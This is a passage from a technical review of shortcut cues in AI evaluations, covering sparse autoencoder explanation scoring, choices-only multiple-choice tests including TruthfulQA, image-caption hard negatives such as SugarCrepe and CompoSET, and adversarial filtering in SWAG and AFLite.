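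Chen reconstructed those marks because the runs don't record them. If the marks in the negatives are instead placed at random, the centre rule scores 0.880, still above the language models on average but no longer clearly ahead across individual runs. Random placement doesn't affect a rule that only counts marks, which scores 0.969 because negatives average 3.6 marks and positives 1.9. Newer runs on a Gemma model use longer snippets in which the peak can be anywhere. This lowers the centre rule's score to 0.552 but doesn't remove the counting cue, and the counting rule scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models.

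#### Did the scorers use the cue?

Chen's own evidence suggests that the scorers mostly didn't rely on the centre mark. In a sample of 50 features, this cue pointed to the wrong answer on only 16 items per scorer. Eleven were positives without a mark on the centre, and each of the three scorers accepted nine or ten of them. The other five were negatives with a marked centre, and all three scorers rejected every one. Sixteen items are too few to exclude occasional use of the cue. It is also unclear whether the scorers used the counting cue, since features on which the counting rule does well also tend to get higher scores from the language models.

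Chen also did not find that the position cue changes which features score highest. For 49 features, a commercial model called Jev simulated activations on the stored snippets and on natural text cut at random points. Its average correlation fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the natural text, but the two rankings of features were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen had decided before the test to count the cue as harmful if the snippet scores tracked it more closely than they tracked the natural-text scores, which they did not. Chen notes that this doesn't prove that no reordering occurred, because the test was never tried on data where reordering was known to exist.

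On the natural text, Jev's score dropped to 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled among features, so it was evidently using them. A model trained on the stored snippets may behave quite differently. Chen trained a small network to predict activations from snippets and explanations. When trained without the explanations, the same network still reached 83% of that version's score on new features. Such cues are most dangerous when a scorer has had the chance to learn them.

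### Telling a feature from its neighbours

Even a test with perfectly balanced marks could be too easy, because its negatives are usually random text, and an explanation that names only the topic would do well on them. Other findings also suggest that good scores are easy to get. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using two measures in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders. One is Spurious Correlation Removal, which is meant to test whether features can separate a concept from something that merely accompanies it.

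One response is to forbid topical explanations. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters features with a language model instructed to compare the meaning or function of the marked words, and not to treat similar sentence topics as enough. This relies on the model to distinguish a shared topic from a shared meaning or function. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead choose negative sentences that are similar to the positive ones, so that an overly broad explanation leads to wrong predictions.

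*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) takes the negative examples from other features, because experts who hand-labelled 722 features from two language models had used only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. According to the experts' notes, some of these were active in algebra and others in scientific writing. The label names the grammatical concept correctly but omits the topic, which is the opposite of the usual mistake. Random negatives would not reveal either mistake.

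McCann's discrimination score works as follows. For a given feature, find the others that are most often active on the same texts. For each of these neighbours, draw pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour. A language model reads the explanation and rates how likely the feature is to be active on each text. The score is the share of pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher rating. "Plural nouns" should score about 0.5 against another feature for plural nouns, however well it predicts the feature on ordinary text, while "plural nouns in algebra" could score much higher. (The published formula gives no credit for ties, so a judge that rated both texts equally would produce 0. Counting ties as half would correct this.)

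McCann proposes this score but has not run it with a language model. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score. It could also penalise a good explanation, because if a model has features for the same concept in several layers, no accurate description of the concept will distinguish them.

#### The closest thing to a trial

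Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a similar test for another purpose. In many language models, a few enormous values cause a single direction to account for most of the variation in the activations. Autoencoders trained on the same data rebuild that direction from different features in each training run, and those features dominate rankings of importance. Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training and add it back after. To see whether this makes the important features easier to explain, they had one language model write explanations and another use them to predict which texts activate the feature, then swapped the two models' roles.

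The evaluation used up to 50 random negatives per feature and up to 50 harder ones, which were texts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For randomly chosen features of ordinary autoencoders, the AUC averaged over eight models fell from 0.79 with random negatives to 0.68 with harder ones when Qwen wrote the explanations, and from 0.76 to 0.68 when Mistral did. The harder negatives thus removed between 30% and 40% of the advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5).

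The harder negatives also changed the conclusion about the correction. The table shows how much the correction raised or lowered the AUC for the 100 most important features.

| Model under study | Qwen explains, random negatives | Qwen explains, harder negatives | Mistral explains, random negatives | Mistral explains, harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.26 | +0.22 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
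| Pythia-160M | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.19 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

With random negatives, the correction helps in the first five models whichever model writes the explanations. With harder negatives and Mistral's explanations, it still clearly helps in only one of the five. Delisle and Tan give margins of error only for the random negatives, mostly ±0.04 to ±0.07, so the smallest differences in the table mean little. The loss for Llama roughly doubles, which is well outside such a margin.

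After the correction, explanations of the most important features scored 0.70 to 0.77 on random negatives but only 0.58 to 0.64 on harder ones, in all eight models and with either explainer. These explanations therefore mostly convey the general area in which a feature is active. The lower scores may be due to the explanations, which were limited to one sentence, or to a judge that ignored their finer points. It may also be that a sentence can't express the differences between neighbouring features. Having people write explanations for the same features while looking at the neighbours' texts would help to identify the cause.

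## Can a model find the right option without seeing the question?

Checking whether a concept detector relies on topic takes access to a model's activations. Multiple-choice benchmarks allow a much simpler check: hide the question, show a model only the options, and compare its score with chance. If nothing about the options gave away the correct one, no system could beat guessing in the long run. This is a partial-input test, like the hypothesis-only one that Gururangan and colleagues ran on language inference. (For image captions, the equivalent is to hide the image.)

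*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four language models on three benchmarks, showing them only the answer options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a rule that always picks the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the experiment with twelve newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 college subjects) and Super GPQA (285 graduate subjects).

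Every model scored well above chance without seeing the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gets about 25%. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was much higher with the question. On Super GPQA, however, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did almost as well without the question as with it when answering immediately, though the gap widened when they reasoned first.

Reasoning helped mainly when models could see the question. It significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was shown, but in only 15 when it was not. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high barely increased its score when it saw only the options.

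### Separating content from position

Some models beat chance without reading the options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested models on four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. With the questions hidden, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%. It picked option A 92% of the time, and A happened to be correct for 29% of the questions.

To correct for such habits, Ovcharov multiplies the share of a model's answers in each position by the share of correct answers in that position, then adds the four products. The sum is the score the model's habit alone would produce. The table compares it with the actual scores on 8,128 questions.

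| Model | Score without the question | Expected from position habit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

As a further check, Ovcharov tested 400 of the questions with the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores content picks each position at a fixed rate. Those rates add up to 1, so its four accuracies must too, for an average of 25%. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 2.01, an average of 50%.

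Haiku scored low because of how Ovcharov chose the questions. Ovcharov gave Haiku the options for each of the full exam's 11,990 questions in eight random orders, then dropped the questions that Haiku answered correctly at least five times. GPT-5.6 could still answer half of the remaining questions without seeing them, so a benchmark that one model can't answer without the questions may still be answerable by a stronger one.

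The exam has been public since 2024, so the stronger models might have memorized it. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one wrong option and asking models to reproduce it, since they can't work out an examiner's invented wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases. But with the question hidden, it picked the right option no more often in those cases than in the others, so memory doesn't seem to explain its score.

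Knowledge of the law probably explains more of it. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do without an adult. The correct option is to "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option changes "minor" to "various". A model that knows the civil code can recognise the genuine phrase without seeing the question.

Models can't pick out the right option without the question when the options mean nothing by themselves. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the four-option questions list numbered statements and offer choices such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% on these with the question and 22.8% without it.

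### An odd one out, or a good guess at the question?

Recognising a legal phrase is very different from identifying the longest option. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger looked for this difference in reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. They analysed 180 traces that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B produced when given ARC options without the questions.

In some traces, models relied on trivial cues. One chose 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number on the list. Such cues were more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer. In other traces, models recalled relevant facts or ruled out options that were false in themselves, such as rabbits eating mice. In many, the model tried to work out what the question must have been. Its guess matched the real question 83% of the time when it chose the correct option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong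 one.

Traces are imperfect evidence of how a model chose its answer, because a model can write reasons that played no part in its choice. These traces passed some basic checks; for example, GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its trace more than 90% of the time. This shows that the traces are consistent with the answers, but not that the stated reasons led to them.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) illustrate the two routes with a question whose options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, which is the correct answer. A model could pick the soda can as the only drink, which takes no knowledge of the subject. Or it could notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and answer that question. They regard the first route as a flaw in the item, but the second as much less of a problem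 because the model has in effect answered the question.

Their tool counts an item as having a shortcut only if models can find the correct option without the question and the question they infer differs in meaning from the real one. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet attempt each item, a majority vote decides the result, and a language model compares the inferred question with the real one. The team applied the tool to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. It flagged 31% of items in HellaSwag, 23% in Social IQA (a test of social common sense) and 12% in MMLU. In TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of items without the question, but the tool flagged only 6%.

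Both conditions can mislead. A model with no idea what the question was still picks correctly a quarter of the time when there are four options, and the tool then counts its lucky guess as a shortcut. If the three models failed to infer the question for half of MMLU's items and all made the same random guess, luck alone would produce a rate of about 12%. (*MMLU-Pro* also has a rate of 12%, which is harder to put down to luck with up to ten options.)

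The opposite error is possible because the models answer first and infer the question afterwards. A model that picked the soda can because it was the only drink might well then produce a question about recycling. That question would match the real one, and the tool would clear the item. The traces have a similar weakness, since finding the right answer by any means makes it easier to guess the question. To separate answers reached by inferring the question from those reached by a shortcut, a tester could ask one model for the question first, then give that question and the options to a second model.

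Models can't always reconstruct a question from its options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 12 models the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, reconstructed 26.8%, and the weakest 9.3%. A list of four drugs, for example, reveals little about the patient. Depending on the model, 56–71% of the questions were ones it answered correctly in the ordinary format but couldn't reconstruct.

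Accuracy with the question visible was 7.4 points higher on questions that a model could reconstruct. Those questions may have been easier, or the model may have seen them in training. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a correct reconstruction can come from either memory or inference, and their test doesn't distinguish between them.

### How TruthfulQA was repaired, and what remained

TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice form paired one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones, many of which were paraphrases of each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports what Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, and Mark Kurzeja found in 256 of these questions. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options are smoking weed, drug use, smoking marijuana, and the loss of innocence in children. Only one option can be correct, so smoking weed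 and smoking marijuana, which mean the same thing, must both be wrong. The loss of innocence is also the only option that doesn't concern drugs.

Guessing would have scored 22.4% on these questions, and always picking the odd one out scored 73%. Combining both rules could reach 79.6% in theory, although Turner later said that this figure might be slightly too high because of a labelling error. When the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro identify the paraphrases and the odd ones out without seeing the question, they reached about 67%. GPT-4, which could see the question, had scored 60% at its release.

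The benchmark's creators responded with a new version, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). They kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question, chosen to be similar in length and format where possible. They argued that models hadn't exploited the old flaw much, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new version. They reasoned that capable models should have done better with the extra options if those options had contained useful clues.

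That argument is weak, because reducing the options to two raises the score for guessing from about 22% to 50%. A model could have gained by picking the odd one out on some of the old questions and lost more on others because of the extra wrong answers. It would then have scored higher on the new version even though it had exploited the flaw in the old one.

The answers in the new version also contain clues to which ones are correct. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by six surface features, which cover negation, hedging, length and repetition of words. A simple classifier that used only these features told correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The strongest cue was negation, which begins 25% of correct answers and 6% of incorrect ones.

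They note that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. This explains the cue, but the cue is still a problem because a system that denied every popular belief would do well on the benchmark and be wrong about the popular beliefs that are true.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone, and it reached 83% on the new TruthfulQA. Some of that accuracy could come from knowledge, since a sentence such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine" is recognisably true without the question. But the six features behind the 68.9% result contain no knowledge of the world, so that result must come from style.

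This makes the 6% from *BenchMarker* look less reassuring. TruthfulQA's answers often restate the question, so a model can usually infer the question from them regardless of how it chose its answer, and an item with a strong cue can still pass.

### What exam writers look for in wrong answers

The most basic way that people who write exams for students find weak wrong answers is to count how many test-takers choose each one, since an option that almost nobody picks doesn't make the question harder. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) cites a common guideline that every wrong answer should attract about 5% of test-takers, except on questions that more than 90% get right.

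*Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (Diener, Frick and Kriek, 2026) uses entropy to measure how wrong answers spread across the distractors. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the class that chose a given distractor. Suppose a question has four distractors and 16 of 20 students get it wrong. If all 16 choose the same distractor, the entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8, or 0.26 bits. If four students choose each, it is 1.86 bits, the maximum for 16 wrong answers. A low value suggests a shared misconception, while a high one suggests guessing. Earlier interviews had documented the common misconceptions on a standard mechanics test. For the questions with the least scattered wrong answers, most of those answers matched the misconception documented for that question.

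AI benchmarks rarely come with thousands of students' answers, so Song and Park use the probabilities that three small open models assign to the options. For each question, they set aside the model's top choice, rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, and divide their entropy by its maximum. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the result is 1, because the remaining options are equally likely. With 0.70, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.27.

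Probabilities of 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 also give 1, although none of the last three options is a serious rival, so Song and Park report the top probability alongside this number. A low value can also come from a single strong distractor, which may be just what the question needs. There was little agreement between models on which questions had high values, so Song and Park use the measure only to describe whole benchmarks.

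Their other experiments are easier to interpret. In one, they masked every word of the question. In another, they kept the question but replaced the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities. The table shows the three models' average accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions per benchmark. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

| Benchmark | Original questions | Question masked | Cities as wrong options |
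|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4% | 40.5% | 99.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% | 99.1% |
| *HellaSwag* | 73.3% | 58.0% | 98.5% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% | 98.6% |

The models kept most of their advantage over chance on HellaSwag without the text that the endings were supposed to continue, but lost nearly all of it on CommonsenseQA without the question. The last column shows that a high score means little when the wrong answers are absurd. Models that missed 40% of the MMLU questions got almost all of them right once the alternatives were cities. Of the 30 questions they still missed, 15 were phrased with "not" or "except", which made the cities correct answers too.

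City names are an extreme violation of another rule for exam writers, that the options should be alike in content. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger give a milder case. An ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, and the engine is the correct answer. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. This is only one item, and the replacement moved the cue to a wrong answer instead of removing it.

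Exam writers also have rules about wording, and *BenchMarker* checks items against 19 of them, including whether the distractors are plausible. Benchmarks based on student exams broke far fewer rules than those written by crowd workers or generated automatically. Implausible distractors were among the five most common faults. They appeared in 17% of items in *MMLU-Pro*, where a language model wrote the extra options, compared with 7% in the original MMLU.

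### Do models use the leak when they can see the question?

A model that scores well without the question may still use the question when it has one. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much the model relies on the question. A model that scores 90% with the question and 55% without it may have used the question on every item, not just on 35% of them.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this more directly by giving two questions the same pair of options but different correct answers. One question's answer might be "the sun" and the other's "the rain". A rule that uses only the options will choose the same one both times, so it gets one of the two questions right and scores 50%. Balepur and Rudinger collected 820 questions by searching six commonsense benchmarks for pairs where each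 question's correct answer appeared, in almost the same words, among the other's wrong answers.

The 12 models ranked almost the same on the new set as on the original benchmarks, although any model that owed its original rank to cues in the options should have dropped. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

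Later attempts to remove leaky items produced similar results. Namjoo and colleagues dropped the pairs in the new TruthfulQA that contributed most to their six cues, keeping 476 of 790. Their classifier's AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, but the ranking of 14 models on the smaller set closely matched the original ranking. When *BenchMarker* removed the items it had flagged for shortcuts, the order of ten models didn't change. In most benchmarks, those models were no more accurate on flagged items than on others. On TruthfulQA, they averaged 60% on flagged items and 78% on the rest.

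None of this proves that the models ignored the cues. If every model gains equally from a cue, all the scores are too high but the ranking stays the same. Flagged items might also be harder for other reasons, which would hide any gain from the cues. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) compared 27 models with and without options on 15 benchmarks and found that reasoning models are especially good at using the options when the question is also shown. But options can also help legitimately, for instance by letting a model check its calculation against them.

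A score at chance is equally limited evidence, because a different system might find cues the first one missed. Chizhov and colleagues cleaned up *HellaSwag* into a smaller version, GoldenSwag, and models given only the endings did worse on it than on the original. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the endings, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on *HellaSwag*.

If a model beats chance without seeing the question, and position habits have been ruled out, the options must therefore contain information about the answer. The model may not rely on that information when it can see the question, though. Testing this requires showing the question in items where it and the cue in the options point to different answers, such as the exothermic reaction item with the gas stove among the options. A model that uses the question should choose the stove, while one that still picks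 the odd one out should choose the bottle.

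## Do hard negatives bring cues of their own?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger removed one odd option but created another when they replaced the car engine with a gas stove. Making hard negatives always carries this risk, because changing an answer can leave traces of the change. Researchers have documented these traces most fully in image-caption benchmarks, where a model is given a picture and must pick the original caption over an altered version.

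Three early benchmarks of this kind, CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList, used rule-based programs to replace a word in a caption, swap two words or shuffle the sentence. The results included "The grass is eating the horse", "Empty zebras" and "There is a words", which a reader can reject without seeing the picture.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, measured the problem with two models that read only text. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other scores grammar. Each model chose the caption it scored higher. On nine of ten tasks from these benchmarks, a text-only model did better than all 17 versions of CLIP tested, even though CLIP was also given the picture.

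### Balancing the scores

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe as a replacement, using photographs and captions from a large collection called COCO. They had ChatGPT alter the captions and told it to keep them fluent and sensible. It replaced an object, attribute or relation, swapped two objects or attributes, or added an object or attribute. The researchers left out negation because the word "not" would reveal which caption was wrong. They checked the altered captions against the pictures and removed any that were still true. If a man and a child are sitting on a sofa, for example, changing "child" to "girl" may leave the caption correct.

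Fluent captions can still look slightly less natural than the originals, so the last stage balanced the pairs:

1. For each pair, subtract the negative's Vera score from the original caption's, and do the same with the grammar scores. A gap above zero means that the original looks better.
2. Use the two gaps as coordinates to place the pair in a square, and divide the square into a grid.
3. Match each cell with the one opposite it through the centre. If the originals in one cell look better by about 0.3 for plausibility and 0.1 for grammar, the negatives in the opposite cell look better by the same amounts.
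4. Keep all the pairs in the emptier of the two cells, and a random sample of the same size from the fuller one.

If one cell has 60 pairs and its opposite has 20, then 20 pairs remain in each. Choosing the better-looking caption is then right for half of the remaining pairs. Apart from small differences within a cell, the two gaps no longer depend on which caption is correct, so no rule that uses only the gaps can beat 50%. On the final 7,512 pairs, Vera scored between 49% and 50% on every type of edit and the grammar model scored exactly 50%, while people scored 97–100%.

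This guarantee doesn't cover every cue in the two models' scores. Suppose the original and the negative score 0.9 and 0.7 in one pair, and 0.1 and 0.3 in another. The gaps cancel out, but a rule can still get both pairs right by picking the higher score when both are above 0.5 and the lower score otherwise. The guarantee also doesn't cover features that neither model measures, such as length.

### A blind model that beats CLIP

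Length was a strong cue. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) gave SugarCrepe's captions to language models without the pictures. One was LLaMA 2, which chose the caption with the higher total probability. Every extra word lowers that total, so this method tends to favor shorter captions. Another was a small captioning model that they trained on captioned web images and then on COCO.

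| Edit | CLIP, with the picture | LLaMA 2, blind | Captioning model, blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68.2% | 93.6% | 99.3% |
| Added object | 77.2% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Replaced relation | 69.2% | 67.4% | 81.6% |
| Replaced object | 90.9% | 46.3% | 71.6% |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0% | 69.5% | 78.4% |
| Swapped objects | 61.4% | 68.7% | 74.4% |
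| Average | 72.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% |

The blind captioning model beat CLIP by 9.5 points on average. Its lead was largest where ChatGPT had made the negative by adding something to the caption, since the negative is then nearly always longer. Averaging LLaMA's log-probability over the words reversed this length cue. The caption with the higher average was correct for only 16.3% of the added objects, so choosing the one with the lower average would have scored 83.7%. A plausible reason is that the added words are easy to predict from the words before them, which raises the average.

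Length can't be the only cue, because the blind model also beat CLIP on swaps, which hardly change the length. But CLIP beat the blind model when the edit replaced an object or an attribute, so the picture clearly helped there.

The blind model's lead of 9.5 points depends on the choice of models. This CLIP is one of the smaller versions, and the best version in Hsieh and colleagues' results nearly ties the blind model, averaging 81.9% over the same seven edits. The blind model also gained about 3 points from training on COCO, which taught it what the original captions usually sound like. Even so, a model can score above 80% on SugarCrepe without seeing the pictures.

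Balancing had been effective against the grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used, which averaged 52.7% when Udandarao and colleagues tested it. But two other models from the same family scored 68%, and Flan-T5, a larger language model, scored 79.5%.

### Hard to answer, easy to spot

These are the same negatives that Beňová and colleagues found harder for image-text models than captions those models had wrongly retrieved. The two findings are compatible because how hard a negative is depends on the model, and a cue in the captions helps only a model that can detect it. CLIP got 68% of the added attributes right, although the captions alone were enough to get 99% right.

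CLIP's training may explain why it misses so much. It learns to match each picture with its caption among captions of other pictures. Those usually mention different things, so knowing which words a caption contains is often enough. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how pictures and captions arise, a text encoder can perform as well as possible in training without detecting swaps, replacements or additions in captions. The proof doesn't show that training produces such encoders, but it gives a reason other than plausibility or length for these negatives to be hard.

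The cues may therefore contribute little to CLIP's own score on SugarCrepe, but they could make comparisons with models that are better at language misleading. A system that scores each caption by its probability given the picture will tend to favour short, natural captions, and readers could mistake its higher score for better vision.

### Making a blind pass impossible

*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026), a newer benchmark, is scored so that a model cannot succeed without seeing the pictures. It uses 80 generated, realistic scenes and about 22 edited versions of each, 1,776 in all. Each edit changes one thing, such as the colour of a tin, in both the picture and the caption. On average, only 8% of the pixels change, compared with about 97% in benchmarks that pair separate pictures.

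A model scores all four combinations of the two pictures and two captions. It passes if both correct combinations score higher than both incorrect ones. Four scores can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those rank the two correct combinations first, so a model that scores at random passes 16.7% of the time.

The condition for passing has a useful equivalent. Let M be half the difference between the sum of the two correct scores and the sum of the two incorrect ones. Let C be half the difference between the two captions' total scores, and I half the difference between the two pictures' totals. The model passes exactly when

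M > |C| and M > |I|

M measures how well the model matches pictures with captions, while C and I measure its preference for one caption or one picture regardless of the match. A model has an M of zero and always fails if it ignores the picture or merely adds a preference for certain captions to a preference for certain pictures. The cues in SugarCrepe would therefore not help a model here.

Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, which process the picture and the caption separately, as CLIP does. All of them scored below chance. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, passed 13.9% of the time, although it scored 84.3% on SugarCrepe, where chance is 50%.

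Scores below chance are easy to misread, because a strong preference for one caption can cause them. Suppose the original caption scores 0.30 with its own picture and 0.29 with the edited one, while the edited caption scores 0.25 with the original picture and 0.26 with its own. Each caption scores higher with the right picture, and M is 0.01. But the model favours the original caption by more than that (C is 0.04), so it fails by choosing that caption for the edited picture too. When an edit swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8% of the time, which Delisle and Perona take as evidence that the models systematically prefer the wrong pairing. A strong preference for one caption would produce the same result even in a model that was only guessing at the match. The share of cases with M above zero, which is 50% by chance, would distinguish the two explanations.

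The low scores also don't establish Delisle and Perona's conclusion that earlier progress was "likely an artifact of benchmark design". Nearly identical pictures are harder to tell apart, so scores could fall even if models had used no shortcut cues before. On Winoground, an older benchmark with the same scoring but separate photographs, the best model also scored below chance, at 15.2%.

A system could still match the edited picture with the edited caption without understanding the edit, by detecting cues in both. The edited pictures come from a separate generation step and may show traces of it, and the edited captions may describe less usual scenes. Someone could rule out this shortcut by training one classifier to recognise the edited pictures and another to recognise the edited captions, and showing that at least one of them scores at chance.

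The task is at least partly solvable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of a sample of 200 items, compared with the 6.25% expected from random guessing. Passing an item required choosing correctly between two options in each of four separate comparisons.

### A check that can miss the cue

In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) made the negatives for their benchmark, COMPASS, by replacing one object, attribute or relation at a time, using suggestions from GPT-4o mini. COMPASS has hundreds of thousands of image-caption pairs, too many to repeat SugarCrepe's human checks and balancing, so they instead tested whether the negatives looked less natural than the true captions.

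Gandhi and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. From the four negatives for each true caption, they took the one closest to it in perplexity, then compared all the negatives chosen this way with all the true captions. The effect size was 0.06–0.10 for objects and attributes and 0.26–0.27 for relations, on a scale where 0 means neither group tends to have higher perplexity. These values correspond to AUCs of about 0.53–0.55 and 0.63. They regard the closest negative as the worst case for a blind model, which has to rank the true caption ahead of all four.

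However, this calculation compares captions of different pictures, while a blind model would compare captions of the same picture. Suppose the true captions have perplexities spread evenly from 20 to 200, and each one's four negatives are 1, 2, 3 and 4 points higher. The effect size is only about 0.01, yet always picking the caption with the lowest perplexity gives a perfect score. A more direct test is to count how often the true caption has the lowest perplexity of the five, where chance is 20%. SugarCrepe's history suggests using several stronger language models as well as GPT-2.

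The check also leaves out half of the paper's main comparison. To measure how much accuracy drops when a model has to combine elements, Gandhi and colleagues compare full captions with sets of short ones such as "There is a sofa in the image." A model has to get every short caption in the set right. For five models without special training on hard negatives, average accuracy was 0.8 to 17.6 points higher with the short captions, depending on the model and the kind of caption. Gandhi and colleagues exempt the short captions from the check because their perplexity mostly reflects how common the replaced word is. But word frequency can itself be a cue. If the true objects tend to have more common names than their replacements, a preference for common words would raise scores on the short captions and make combining elements look harder than it is.

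### Filtering against a model

Another response to cues is to use a model to find them. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering, the method later used to make *HellaSwag*. The task was to choose what happens next in a video from its caption. For each caption, a language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings, and nine were in use at any time. In each round, a trained classifier scored the endings, and the researchers replaced up to two wrong endings that had scored below the real one.

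The filter combined four simple models. One used length and perplexity, another used the words regardless of order, a third used short phrases, and the last used common words and parts of speech. Their combined accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Filtering against the first model alone wasn't enough, which suggests that each kind of cue needs its own detector.

People chose the right ending in SWAG 88% of the time, while the best models at the time scored below 60%. Within months, BERT reached 86.7%. Zellers and colleagues found in the *HellaSwag* paper that BERT still scored 74.8% without the start of the caption, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending. BERT had evidently learned to recognise machine-written endings from traces that the simpler filter had missed.

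When Zellers and colleagues filtered the original endings again with BERT, a stronger filter, BERT's accuracy still settled at about 75%, with chance at 25%. Filtering can only select from the available endings, and too few of these resembled human writing. With endings from GPT, a better language model, accuracy dropped below 30%.

#### Removing whole items

*HellaSwag* used this better generator, but filtering by replacement requires a huge supply of wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of everyday reasoning, introduced AFLite, a lighter method that removes whole items instead. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A language model trained on a small sample of the data first turns each remaining item into a list of numbers. AFLite then splits the items at random many times, and each time trains a simple linear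 classifier on one part and tests it on the other. An item's predictability is the share of its tests in which the classifier got it right. AFLite deletes the most predictable items and repeats the process until too few items exceed a chosen threshold or the data set reaches its minimum size.

This reduced the SNLI inference data from 550,000 training items to 182,000. Model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while human accuracy stayed high.

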